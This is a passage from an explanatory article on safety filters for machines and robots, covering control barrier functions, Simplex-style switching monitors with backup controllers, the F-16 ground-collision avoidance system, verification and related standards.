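where p₁ and p₂ are the two positions and Δ is the smallest permitted distance. Suppose that Δ is 0.2 metres and that a program sends two robots straight at each other at 0.2 metres per second each. When they are half a metre apart, h is 0.21 and falling at a rate of 0.4. With α(h) = h it may fall at only 0.21, so the filter slows both robots to 0.105 metres per second. It divides the correction equally because that gives the smallest sum of squared changes.

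The barrier function is this simple because the filter's model assumes the robots can change velocity instantly, so they need no stopping distance. For heavier or faster machines, such a model would miss states from which a collision is unavoidable, as monitoring only the distance to the wall did for the car.

Ames and colleagues used the same laboratory to test whether barrier functions can also keep robots from running out of energy. Six robots had to monitor an area for longer than their simulated batteries would last, while two others acted as moving obstacles. One of each robot's barrier functions was its stored energy minus the sum of a reserve and the energy needed to reach a charging station. As long as this value stayed non-negative, the robot had enough energy to reach a station. The robots covered the area, avoided the obstacles and left for the charging stations when they needed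 to.

### Stalls and cycles

The filter keeps robots that meet head-on from colliding, but they may block each other. As the distance between them approaches Δ, the filter reduces their speeds to zero. If the program keeps commanding them forward, they stay stopped.

The main objection to CBF filters is that the quadratic program finds the smallest correction for the present instant but does not model where a series of such corrections leads. Garg and colleagues note that engineers often call the resulting actions myopic.

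The point robot stalls if it starts at (5, 0), with the disc exactly between it and the goal. At (4, 0) it proposes a velocity of −4 along the line to the goal, and the filter with α(h) = h limits this to −0.75. At (3.2, 0) the limit is −0.18, and at the disc's edge, (3, 0), it is zero. The robot could easily drive round the disc, but its proposed velocity has no sideways component, so it stops once the filter has removed the component towards the disc.

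With this controller, only the exact line of approach leads to the stall. Let θ be the angle, seen from the disc's centre, between the robot and the stall point. A robot at the disc's edge slides round the disc, away from the stall point, at a speed of 2 sin θ. If it starts 1 degree off the line, it needs about 2.6 seconds to slide far enough round to have a free path to the goal. The stall point is a saddle, meaning that it attracts along one direction and repels along another. In practice, noise in the sensors or motors will push a robot off the line, although it may barely move for a few seconds first.

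With another controller, the same disc can trap the robot. If the robot corrects sideways errors four times as strongly as forward ones, it proposes (−p₁, −4p₂). This controller also reaches the goal from every starting point when there is no obstacle, but at the disc it pulls the robot back towards the centre line faster than the robot can slide away. For this disc, that happens whenever the sideways correction is more than three times as strong as the forward one. With a factor of four, a robot at the disc's edge within 48 degrees of the stall point slides to that point and stays there.

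Mestres and colleagues showed that stalls can occur only on the boundary of the safe set, assuming that the unfiltered controller reaches the goal from everywhere, the goal lies in the interior of the safe set, and every safe state has an action that strictly satisfies the barrier condition. At a stall nothing moves, so ḣ = 0. The filter must also be active there, because the unfiltered controller stops only at the goal. When the filter is active, h falls at the fastest permitted rate, so ḣ = −α(h). Both equations hold only if h = 0, which is the boundary. The location of a stall does not depend on α or on which function h the designer uses to describe the same safe set, so adjusting α cannot remove a stall.

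A stall is unavoidable around a single bounded obstacle in a plane. Some paths pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a path between them does neither. Mestres and colleagues proved that if each stall is either a saddle or a trap, meaning that it attracts all nearby paths, there is one more saddle than there are traps, so the total is odd. The disc fits this count, since the first controller produces one saddle and the second produces one trap with a saddle on each side.

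The obstacle's shape also affects whether the system can get stuck. For some non-convex obstacles, the filter creates traps for every controller that would otherwise reach the goal. In another example, the boundary has a flat stretch, and every point on it is a stall for every linear controller that reaches the goal without the filter.

A filtered system can also keep moving forever without reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues ruled out repeating loops, called limit cycles, in a plane when α is linear and steep enough and the unsafe region has finitely many pieces. Under these conditions, every path that does not go off to infinity ends at the goal or at a stall. In three dimensions they found a counterexample, where a system spiralling towards its goal meets a ball of radius 1 and can then circle on its surface once every 6.3 seconds, whatever the choice of α. The cycle is unstable,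 so a path stays on it only if it starts exactly there or approaches along a few special directions. On the ball's surface, the cycle separates the paths that end in a stall from those that get round the ball. Some systems with fewer actuators than state variables have a worse problem, because staying safe forces the state to grow without limit for certain safe sets and starting states.

None of these outcomes breaks the safety guarantee, since the robot never touches the obstacle, but a robot that never arrives has failed at its task. Waiting is also harmless only in some places, such as a laboratory, and not in a lane of traffic.

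One remedy is to design the controller with the filter in mind. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) jointly tune the strength of the controller's corrections, the slope of α and the weights in the quadratic program. Their algorithm simulates the filtered robot from 512 random starting points at a time, measures its distance from the goal during and at the end of each run, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that distance. Each update keeps the unfiltered controller stable, so the designer can stop tuning at any time and still have a usable controller.

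They tested this on point robots in a plane. In a disc-shaped arena, the initial controller produced two stalls, one of them a trap, and tuning removed both. With a single round obstacle, tuning turned a trap into what appears to be a single saddle, the best possible result for a linear controller. In an arena with five elliptical obstacles, tuning removed three traps. Some unstable stalls remained, but every simulated path reached the goal.

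These are simple systems with linear controllers, and the tuning uses the positions of the obstacles. If the obstacles move, traps may return. The method also makes the controller and filter less independent. The Robotarium's operators, for instance, can choose the filter's α and weights but cannot retune users' programs.

Garg and colleagues describe another remedy, a filter that predicts whether the robot will violate a limit later and adjusts the action before the ordinary barrier condition would require it. A planner that proposes a path round the obstacle also helps, because the filter then has little to correct.

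### When barriers conflict

Most machines have more than one limit. Each barrier function adds one inequality to the quadratic program, and the action must satisfy every inequality. Six robots, for example, form 15 pairs, so they need 15 inequalities just to avoid colliding with each other.

When there are several barrier functions, a single action must satisfy all of their inequalities at once. Suppose the car approaching the wall must also keep a speed of at least 1, as an aircraft must fly fast enough to stay in the air. The second barrier function is h₂ = x₂ − 1. Its rate of change is u, so with α(h₂) = h₂ the condition is u ≥ −(x₂ − 1). At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.2, the wall condition is u ≤ −0.77 and the speed condition is u ≥ −0.2. The brakes can satisfy either condition but not both, so the quadratic program has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues state the requirement that a solution exists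 for each barrier separately, which is sufficient for one barrier but not for two.

A steeper α temporarily removes the conflict. With a = 4, the two bounds become −0.07 and −0.8, and any action between them is acceptable. But the car is still driving at a wall that it may neither hit nor stop in front of, so no sequence of actions is safe. A larger a only delays the point at which the program fails.

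Designers can avoid some conflicts by deciding beforehand which requirements may give way. In the adaptive cruise control described by Ames and colleagues, a hard barrier requires the car to keep a distance of at least τ times its speed from the vehicle ahead. If τ is 2 seconds, a car at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres. The driver's chosen speed is a soft constraint, which the program can violate for a penalty. When the two conflict, the car slows down. The energy experiment also made monitoring the area a soft constraint, so the robots could leave their posts to recharge.

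Merging several barrier functions into one is another option. The smallest of the individual values is non-negative exactly when all of them are, but this minimum has kinks where one limit takes over from another. Chen and colleagues use a smooth approximation:

h̃ = −(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M))

The merged function never exceeds the true minimum and lies below it by at most log(M)/β, where M is the number of functions merged. With ten functions and β = 5, the difference is at most 0.46. The merged safe set is therefore slightly smaller than the original, but the filter has a single inequality again and can use the projection formula. Merging does not resolve a real conflict between constraints, because the merged function must itself be a CBF, and it cannot be one for the car that may neither stop nor hit the wall.

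A filter therefore needs a rule for when the program has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready. Llanes and Coogan build this into software for drones in *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*. If no action satisfies all the constraints, a backup controller slows the drone down and steers it back to where it was.

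## How a monitor switches to a backup controller

A CBF filter uses the backup controller only when its quadratic program has no solution. A switching monitor cannot adjust an action, so it relies on the backup controller for every correction. In each control cycle, the monitor must predict whether the backup controller could still keep the machine within its limits after the proposed action.

### The four parts

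Hobbs and colleagues divide this design, the Simplex architecture, into a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and decision logic. The backup controller computes a safe response to the current state in every cycle, whether or not it is needed. The monitor predicts whether the machine is about to cross a safety boundary. The decision logic selects which action to send to the actuators and determines when to return control to the primary controller.

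Some backup controllers, such as the car's emergency brake, handle only the emergency. Hobbs and colleagues call these recovery controllers. They brake or swerve, then return control as soon as possible. A reversionary controller takes over the rest of the task and does it more simply, perhaps less well. The trusted controller in the Simplex pendulum demonstration had to be reversionary, because a pendulum falls over unless something keeps balancing it.

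A complex machine may need monitors at several levels. On an unmanned aircraft, one monitor can check the commands that keep the aircraft stable, while others check the steering towards the next waypoint, the waypoints themselves and the assignment of tasks. The aircraft can then discard an unsafe waypoint before the autopilot tries to reach it.

### Testing the next state

The simplest monitor checks only the current state and calls the backup controller when h falls below a threshold ε. (Hobbs and colleagues reverse this inequality in a worked example, which would engage the backup deep inside the safe set and release it at the edge.) The threshold must be at least as large as the largest possible drop in h in one control cycle. For the car with ten cycles per second, one cycle of full throttle at speed x₂ lowers h by 0.4(x₂ + 0.05), so ε = 0.82 is enough for speeds up to 2 metres per second.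 But the monitor then also takes over when h falls below 0.82 in a car moving at 0.2 metres per second, even though one cycle could lower h by only 0.1.

Testing the proposed action avoids this. Let F(x, u) be the predicted state one cycle after the machine carries out action u in state x. Let S be a safe set that is forward invariant under the backup controller u_b. In each cycle the monitor does the following:

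1. Predict the next state, x⁺ = F(x, u_des).
2. If x⁺ is in S, output the proposed action u_des.
3. Otherwise, output the backup action u_b(x).

A short induction proves that this keeps the machine safe. Suppose the state at cycle k is in S. If the monitor accepts the proposal, the next state is in S, because the monitor has just checked that. If it rejects the proposal, the backup controller acts, and the next state is in S because S is forward invariant under that controller. A machine that starts in S therefore stays there, whatever the primary controller proposes, and it never breaks a limit because S lies inside the constraint set.

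The difficult part is to find a set S that is invariant under the backup. For the car, S is the familiar set with h ≥ 0, and the backup is full braking. One cycle changes the position to x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.005u and the speed to x₂ + 0.1u. With u = −1, the new value of h is

−2(x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.005) − (x₂ − 0.1)² = −2x₁ − x₂²

which is exactly the old value. Full braking therefore keeps the car in S for as long as it is moving forward, and if it stops during a cycle, it stops in front of the wall.

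Now let the car start 1 metre from the wall at 1.2 metres per second, with a network that always proposes full throttle:

| Time (s) | Position x₁ | Speed x₂ | h | h after another 0.1 s of full throttle | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1 (accepted) |
| 0.1 | −0.875 | 1.3 | 0.06 | −0.48 | −1 (backup) |
| 0.2 | −0.75 | 1.2 | 0.06 | −0.44 | −1 (backup) |
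| 0.3 | −0.635 | 1.1 | 0.06 | −0.40 | −1 (backup) |

The monitor accepts the first proposal because the car could still stop 3 centimetres short of the wall afterwards. It rejects the second because the car could then no longer stop before the wall. The car then brakes fully for 1.2 seconds, until it has slowed to 0.1 metres per second and has just enough room for another tenth of a second of throttle.

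In the same starting state, where the monitor still permits full throttle, the CBF filter with α(h) = h brakes at 77% of full force. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both designs from a standing start 1.75 metres from the wall. Under the switching rule, the car accelerates at full throttle for 1.3 seconds, reaches 1.3 metres per second and then brakes as hard as it can. The CBF filter starts to limit the throttle at about 0.66 metres per second. The monitor leaves the primary controller more freedom, but the passengers go from full acceleration to full braking within one cycle.

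Designers can add a margin by testing against a smaller set inside S. The region between the two sets acts as a buffer. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller that steers the machine from the buffer back into the smaller set, so that it can recover from a disturbance. Full braking does not return the car to the smaller set, because it holds h constant instead of raising it.

### Simulating the backup run

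The safe set of a jet above a mountain range can't be written as a one-line formula like the car's, but a monitor can instead simulate what the backup controller would do. This requires only a small backup set B that lies inside the constraint set and is invariant under the backup controller. For the car, B contains the states in which the car has not passed the wall and is standing still or moving away from it. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup set may consist of circles that it can fly at a safe height.

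The monitor looks N cycles ahead:

1. Predict the next state, x⁺ = F(x, u_des).
2. Simulate the backup controller from x⁺ for N cycles.
3. If every simulated state is in the constraint set and the last one is in B, output u_des.
4. Otherwise, output u_b(x).

To prove that this is safe, let S be the set of states that pass the test in step 3. If S is invariant under the backup controller, the earlier induction applies unchanged. To show that S is invariant, suppose the backup controller acts for one cycle from a state in S. The run from the new state is the old run without its first state and with one more cycle at the end. The old states met the limits, and the added cycle starts in B, so it also ends in B. The new state therefore passes the test too, which means S is invariant.

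In the car example, this monitor makes the same decisions as before without using the function h. The simulated car stops 3 centimetres in front of the wall after the first proposal and ends up 24 centimetres past it after the second.

The simulation must be long enough for the car to stop. The car needs 13 cycles to stop from 1.3 metres per second. If the monitor simulates only 10, the car is still rolling when the simulation ends, so the monitor rejects the first proposal as well. With a horizon of one second, it would reject any proposal that takes the car above 1 metre per second, however far the car is from the wall. A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation, but engineers have to find that set in advance.

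Hobbs and colleagues see simulation as the practical choice for complex machines and as easier to adapt to change. If an obstacle moves, the monitor only has to update the simulation, whereas a precomputed safe set may need to be calculated again. But predictions become less accurate as the simulation gets longer. Some CBF filters also derive their barrier conditions from simulated backup runs.

### Why the backup need not be trustworthy

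Both proofs rely on a fixed backup controller with a set it is known to keep invariant. That is awkward if the best available backup is itself a neural network or a search program that sometimes fails. Hobbs and colleagues describe a way round this: the monitor stores the last backup plan that passed its test. A plan here is a list of actions that keeps the machine within its limits and takes it to B, where some simple action, such as holding the brake, keeps it. In each cycle, the monitor proceeds as follows:

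1. Predict the state x⁺ that would follow the proposed action.
2. Ask the backup planner for a plan that starts at x⁺, and simulate that plan.
3. If the plan passes, carry out the proposed action and store the new plan in place of the old one.
4. If it fails, or does not arrive in time, carry out the next action of the stored plan.

If the machine starts with a valid plan, it always has one. After step 3, the stored plan starts from the state the machine is about to enter. After step 4, the machine has moved one state along the old run, and the rest of the list still leads to B. When the list is used up, the machine is in B.

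In the car example, the stored plan after the first cycle is to brake fully for 13 cycles. If the planner then proposes to speed up and swerve into the wall, the simulation shows the crash, the monitor discards the proposal, and the car brakes. A poor planner makes the monitor reject actions that a better planner would have made safe, but it cannot cause a crash. Engineers still have to trust the simulation, the test and the holding action in B. They also have to trust that the machine will follow the stored plan closely, which is harder to ensure for a long plan.

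One of Hobbs and colleagues' examples uses an optimisation program as the backup. A 50-kilogram spacecraft with thrusters of half a newton per axis approaches another spacecraft. It must stay at least half a kilometre away and obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The thrusters are so weak that slowing by 1 metre per second takes 100 seconds, so the monitor has to predict far ahead. Every second, the program searches for a route to an orbit on which the spacecraft can drift safely without using its engines. A family of these orbits forms the backup set, because a spacecraft in orbit can't simply stop. If the program finds a route from the predicted next state, the monitor allows the proposed thrust.

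### Chattering and the return of control

A monitor can switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the wall is far away and the only limit is a top speed of 2 metres per second. The network always proposes full throttle, and the backup always brakes fully. At 1.9 metres per second, the monitor accepts the network's proposal and the car reaches 2.0. Another cycle of throttle would take it to 2.1, so the monitor switches to the backup, which slows the car to 1.9. The car then keeps alternating between full throttle and full braking every tenth of a second. It never exceeds the limit, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that such switching wears out actuators, disturbs onboard equipment and makes the ride unpleasant.

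For the same limit, a CBF filter with h = 2 − x₂ and α(h) = h allows any action up to 2 − x₂. The permitted throttle shrinks gradually as the car speeds up, and the car settles just below 2 metres per second.

Much of the chattering comes from the rule for returning control. The monitor in the example is unlatched, which means it returns control as soon as the next proposal passes the test. A latched monitor keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate release condition is met. If the car must first slow to 1.5 metres per second, it brakes for half a second and then accelerates for half a second, so it completes one cycle per second instead of five. Control can also return after a fixed time on the backup, when the machine reaches a particular position, or when an operator decides. Some systems stay latched until someone resets the computer.

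Latching preserves the safety proof because the backup controller can keep the machine in S indefinitely. However, it reduces performance, since the backup may stay in control long after the danger has passed.

Another remedy is to mix the two commands. The machine carries out (1 − σ)u_des + σu_b, where σ, the backup's weight, rises from 0 to 1 as the machine nears the boundary. This is smoother, but a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the primary controller steers left round a tree and the backup steers right, an equal mixture drives the machine straight into it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two commands can cancel each other out, and that designers who want a proof of safety may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary.

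Jäger and colleagues also argue that CBF filters can chatter, because small fluctuations in the state near the edge of the safe set can turn the barrier condition on and off repeatedly. Hobbs and colleagues maintain that filters of this type eliminate chattering. Their claim holds for the car in an exact model, because the filter's correction starts from zero and grows gradually. The objection from Jäger and colleagues has force when measurements are noisy and α is steep. For the car approaching the wall with α(h) = 4h, the filter allows accelerations up to 2h/x₂ − 1. At 0.1 metres per second, an error of 1 centimetre in the measured position shifts that bound by 0.4, or 40% of full braking.

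### Choosing among several backups

A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop may still have room to swerve. If a monitor simulates both manoeuvres and accepts a proposal when at least one of them works, its safe set contains every state from which the car can either stop or swerve. The proof still holds if the monitor stores which manoeuvre passed and uses it when it rejects the next proposal.

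The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system uses a single manoeuvre. Its counterpart for collisions between aircraft, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, considers nine, and experimental ground-collision systems for small drones and cargo aircraft consider three or more. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a popular rule is to wait until only one workable manoeuvre remains and start it just before it too becomes impossible. This interferes with the pilot as late as possible but leaves no alternative if the last manoeuvre goes wrong.

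Several limits can also call for different recoveries at the same time. For example, an aircraft near the ground may be on a collision course with another aircraft, and diving to avoid it would cause a crash into the ground. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) handles both threats together and rules out any escape that would hit the ground. This gives better solutions but takes much more money and time to develop. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture keeps a separate monitor and recovery for each threat and deals with the most urgent one first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify and replace each part separately, but the aircraft may enter a no-fly zone while avoiding the ground.

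Jäger and colleagues focus on choosing among several recovery controllers for the same task. Each controller has a region of attraction, the set of states from which it is certain to return the machine to normal operation. The monitor can let the primary controller act only where a recovery is known to succeed, so it switches too early if the estimate of this region is cautious. Computing an accurate region while the machine is running may take too long, but a single region computed in advance for all conditions is cautious.

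Before deployment, their method uses a stability analysis to find a core region in which neighbouring paths converge. A second analysis then finds further states from which the controller is certain to reach that core, working separately for different ranges of operating conditions. At run time, the monitor assembles the region that applies to the current conditions and picks a recovery controller, for example the one that will recover fastest.

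Two recovery controllers that would each succeed alone may fail if the monitor keeps alternating between them during a recovery, like a driver who keeps swerving left and right. One standard remedy is to keep each controller in charge for a minimum time. Another is to allow a switch only when some measure of the remaining error has fallen.

Jäger and colleagues tested their design on a small wheeled robot following a path, first in two kinds of simulation and then on real hardware. The monitor kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot driven by a neural network that had learned by imitating examples. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. The maximum matters more than the average because a late decision can be as bad as a wrong one. The robot is a simple system with only two error variables,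 its distance from the path and its heading, so the results do not establish how well the advance analysis scales to an aircraft.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-documented switching monitor outside the laboratory is Auto GCAS, the system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in May 2016. The pilot is the primary controller. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes over. Auto GCAS uses the simulation-based method, with one fixed manoeuvre as the backup.

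The student was from an allied country and was training with the Arizona Air National Guard's 152nd Fighter Squadron, according to Edwards Air Force Base, whose test pilots had flight-tested the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates the flight to 5 May. The aircraft was flying at over 400 knots when the student passed out in the turn, and it fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a cockpit voice called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered a recovery by radio at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, but an unconscious pilot could not act on any of these warnings.

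Auto GCAS took control at about the time of the third call. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, puts the start of the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The student regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder, as Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes, so the student and the system both contributed to the last part of the recovery.

Auto GCAS always rolls the aircraft to wings level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Using a single manoeuvre takes little computing power and lets engineers verify it thoroughly in advance, although a computer could calculate a better escape for each situation. Pilots also know the manoeuvre from their training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity contributed to pilots' good opinion of the system. Auto GCAS stays engaged throughout the recovery and returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

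#### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The designers ranked their requirements in this order, with the system's purpose last. Pilots had flown F-16s without automatic protection for decades, so a system that failed to act would leave them no worse off, but one that acted at the wrong moment could cause an accident. If the navigation unit failed, for instance, the computer might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

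Under "do no harm", Auto GCAS therefore must not start a recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed, or when the aircraft is refuelling in the air, flying too slowly, or flying with its nose too high relative to the airflow. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or start one by hand. Under "do not interfere", the system must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot can switch it off or select a smaller safety buffer for low-level flight. Each exception leaves a gap in protection, which the designers accepted to reduce harmful or unwanted recoveries. The safety proofs for switching monitors assume the backup is available in every cycle, so they do not cover these gaps.

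#### How late is late enough

Warnings that come too early are a nuisance, and pilots will not tolerate many of them. To define "too early", engineers measured the time available, which is how long a pilot could wait before starting a recovery that would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre had been.

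The resulting criterion was 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that available, an attentive pilot would already have pulled up, so the recovery does not count as a nuisance. The system therefore has a 1.5-second window in which it can avoid the ground without a nuisance recovery. An aircraft flying at 652 knots covers about 500 metres in that time.

False alarms matter so much because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one flight in 100,000 heads for the ground unnoticed, and the monitor wrongly intervenes on one flight in 10,000. Pilots would experience ten false recoveries for every real one. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Lift doors, by contrast, should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because an unnecessary reopening takes only a few seconds.

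#### The record so far

Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in late 2014. The highest official count, on the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. A company executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* (December 2026) gave the same figures as a minimum.

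These numbers count only successes, not how often the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily. The laboratory, one of the system's developers, estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, but that figure describes its capability, not its measured performance. Still, it is hard to see what else could have saved the student in the 2016 case.

The system has spread to other aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019, Israel will soon install it in its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported. Auto ICAS, the version that also prevents mid-air collisions, passed its flight tests in 2017, but in 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* reported that it still lacked a suitable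 data link. Auto ICAS needs the link because the positions of other fast-moving aircraft, unlike terrain, can't be stored in advance and must be sent by radio.

### Who checks the checker?

If a system uses a monitor because its primary controller can't be verified, the monitor itself must be verified. If a second monitor is added to watch the first, the second must be verified instead.

Testing helps, but it cannot show on its own that such a system is reliable enough. Before Auto GCAS entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory evaluated 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and recorded no failures, according to Air Combat Command. If the recoveries were independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560 recoveries, at 95% confidence. Commercial aviation's strictest limit is one failure in a billion flight hours. The two figures use different units,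 but no test programme could run long enough to demonstrate a rate that low.

The case for the Simplex architecture is that its backup controller and decision logic are simple enough to verify. For the car, one line of algebra proved that full braking never lowers h, and the decision logic is a single comparison. Engineers can use formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving properties of software and hardware, to show that the program makes this comparison in every possible case. They usually can't produce such a proof for a large neural network.

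Engineers then have to combine the proofs about separate parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they write down what each part assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. In a ground-collision system, the navigation unit might guarantee the aircraft's position to within 20 metres. The path predictor assumes this accuracy and guarantees the predicted height above the terrain to within 50 metres. The decision logic assumes the height prediction is that accurate and guarantees to start the recovery while at least 50 metres of predicted clearance remain. If every assumption matches a guarantee, the proofs combine into one for the whole system.

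An undetected failure in one part breaks the whole sequence, so real systems also check that each component keeps sending a regular signal and that incoming data lie within a plausible range. A separate interlock monitor blocks recoveries that would be dangerous for reasons the flight computer's model doesn't include, such as a robot being attached to another machine.

How much engineers must prove depends on the design. In one approach, Hobbs and colleagues explain, the proof must cover the backup controller, the monitor and the decision logic together. In the other, engineers trust no backup in advance and rely on checking each simulated run, with a stored plan to fall back on. This reduces the number of trusted parts but makes the simulator critical, and it has to finish on time in every cycle. Neither approach helps if the engineers specified the wrong limits, since a monitor can be proved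 correct against a specification that omits a hazard.

#### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM International turned the Simplex architecture into an industry standard for unmanned aircraft. The standard, F3269, was first published in 2017 and revised in 2021. It describes how a monitor and one or more recovery functions can bound the behaviour of a complex function that engineers cannot certify by conventional means. Its supporters favour simple switching logic and preplanned recoveries because these are easier to verify. The revised version also allows other kinds of filter, such as ones based on control barrier functions.

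Regulators have moved in the same direction without settling on one procedure. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, reviewed guidance from aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight and found a shared pattern in which an independent check limits what a learned component can do. They work for a company that sells a system built on this pattern, so they have an interest in finding it, but they acknowledge that the documents do not form a single certification regime. In November 2026, the engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE were still developing a joint process standard for AI in aircraft.

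The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a Simplex-style layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. The monitor would get its thresholds from testing and its safety constraints from formal verification.

#### When a monitor is not worth its cost

The research that persuaded the Air Force to approve Auto GCAS estimated that each dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of aircraft, according to Air Combat Command. Few machines cost as much as a fighter jet, though, and a monitor adds hardware and software that can fail, evidence that certifiers must review, and another target for attackers.

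Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise engineers to ask first whether a simple controller could do the job. If it could, or if they can verify the primary controller exhaustively, they should not add a monitor. They may also leave the monitor out if a failure would not endanger people or the mission.

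## Finding a safe set that limited actuators can maintain

CBF filters and switching monitors both keep a machine inside a set that an engineer has supplied. If that set contains a state from which the machine cannot avoid breaking a limit, the filter lets the machine enter that state. If the set leaves out many safe states, the filter intervenes when there is no danger. A short calculation gave exactly the right set for the car because the car has only two state variables and an obvious emergency action, but the set is harder to find for most machines. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes finding CBFs in a principled way as an open research question, especially when actuators have limits.

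### Relative degree

The natural first choice of barrier function for the car is its distance to the wall, h = −x₁. Its rate of change is −x₂, so with α(h) = h the barrier condition becomes

−x₂ ≥ x₁

which means that the speed must not exceed the distance. The action u does not appear. At 4 metres from the wall, every action satisfies the condition at a speed of 3, including full throttle, and no action satisfies it at a speed of 5. The quadratic program has nothing to adjust.

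The action appears only in the second derivative, ḧ = −u. The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears, so distance has relative degree two for this car. It would have relative degree one if the car could set its speed directly, which is how the Robotarium's filter models its robots. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moves sideways by using its rotors to apply a torque. The torque changes its rate of rotation, then its tilt, then its sideways speed and finally its position, so sideways position has relative degree four with respect to torque.

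### A high-order barrier for the car

A high-order CBF applies the barrier condition repeatedly until the action appears. For the car, this takes two rounds:

1. Start with the distance, ψ₀ = −x₁. It stays non-negative if ψ̇₀ ≥ −aψ₀, where a is a positive constant.
2. Define ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + aψ₀ = −x₂ − ax₁. As long as ψ₁ is non-negative, the inequality in step 1 holds, and the car stays in front of the wall.
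3. Treat ψ₁ as a barrier function and require ψ̇₁ ≥ −aψ₁. Since ψ̇₁ = −u − ax₂, this inequality contains the action.

Solving the last inequality for u gives

u ≤ −2ax₂ − a²x₁

The safe set is now the set of states where ψ₀ and ψ₁ are both non-negative. The car must be in front of the wall, and its speed must be at most a times its distance from the wall. With a = 1, a car 1 metre from the wall at 0.8 metres per second must brake with at least 60% of full force. If the brakes had no limit, this filter would never let the car pass the wall.

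### When the brakes are too weak

The construction did not account for the car's braking limit of u = −1. With a = 1, the set contains the state where the car is 4 metres from the wall and approaching it at 4 metres per second. There the filter requires u ≤ −4, which is at least four times the maximum braking. The car can stop within 4 metres only if its speed is at most about 2.8 metres per second.

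A car can get into this trouble even from a safe start. Suppose it starts at rest 20 metres from the wall and the network always outputs full throttle. The filter first reduces the throttle when the car is 9.96 metres from the wall and moving at 4.48 metres per second. The car needs 10.04 metres to stop from that speed, so a crash is already unavoidable. About half a second later, the required braking exceeds the limit and the quadratic program has no solution. If the car then brakes fully, it hits the wall at 1.9 metres per second.

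A smaller a fixes this. On the edge of the set, the required braking is a² times the distance to the wall, so a = 0.22 is low enough for every start within 20 metres. But the permitted speed 8 metres from the wall then falls to 1.8 metres per second, although 4 would be safe. The barrier function from the earlier sections, h = −2x₁ − x₂², avoids this trade-off because it uses the actual stopping distance.

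Even a stopping distance can mislead if the actuators need time to act. A quadrotor slows down by tilting so that its thrust points against its motion, and it can tilt only so fast. Shi, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits*, showed that a barrier function that depends only on the state can therefore classify a state as safe when the quadrotor cannot turn its thrust in time. Their barrier also depends on the previously applied action. In 550 paired episodes with a 13-variable quadrotor model, their controller completed every scenario. A stopping-distance barrier failed in 15% and 25% of episodes in the two scenarios their analysis had singled out.

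### Six ways to obtain a valid set

The guarantees in this table hold for the mathematical model of the machine:

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What comes out | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation by hand | equations of motion and an emergency action | a formula for h | expert time | full, if the algebra is right |
| Sum-of-squares optimisation | polynomial equations and limits | a polynomial h with a proof | grows steeply with the number of variables and the degree | full |
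| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | equations of motion and a grid of states | the viability kernel | exponential in the number of variables | full, up to numerical error |
| Backup CBF | a backup controller and a backup set | limits on the action, from a simulated run | simulation in every cycle | full, for states the backup can save |
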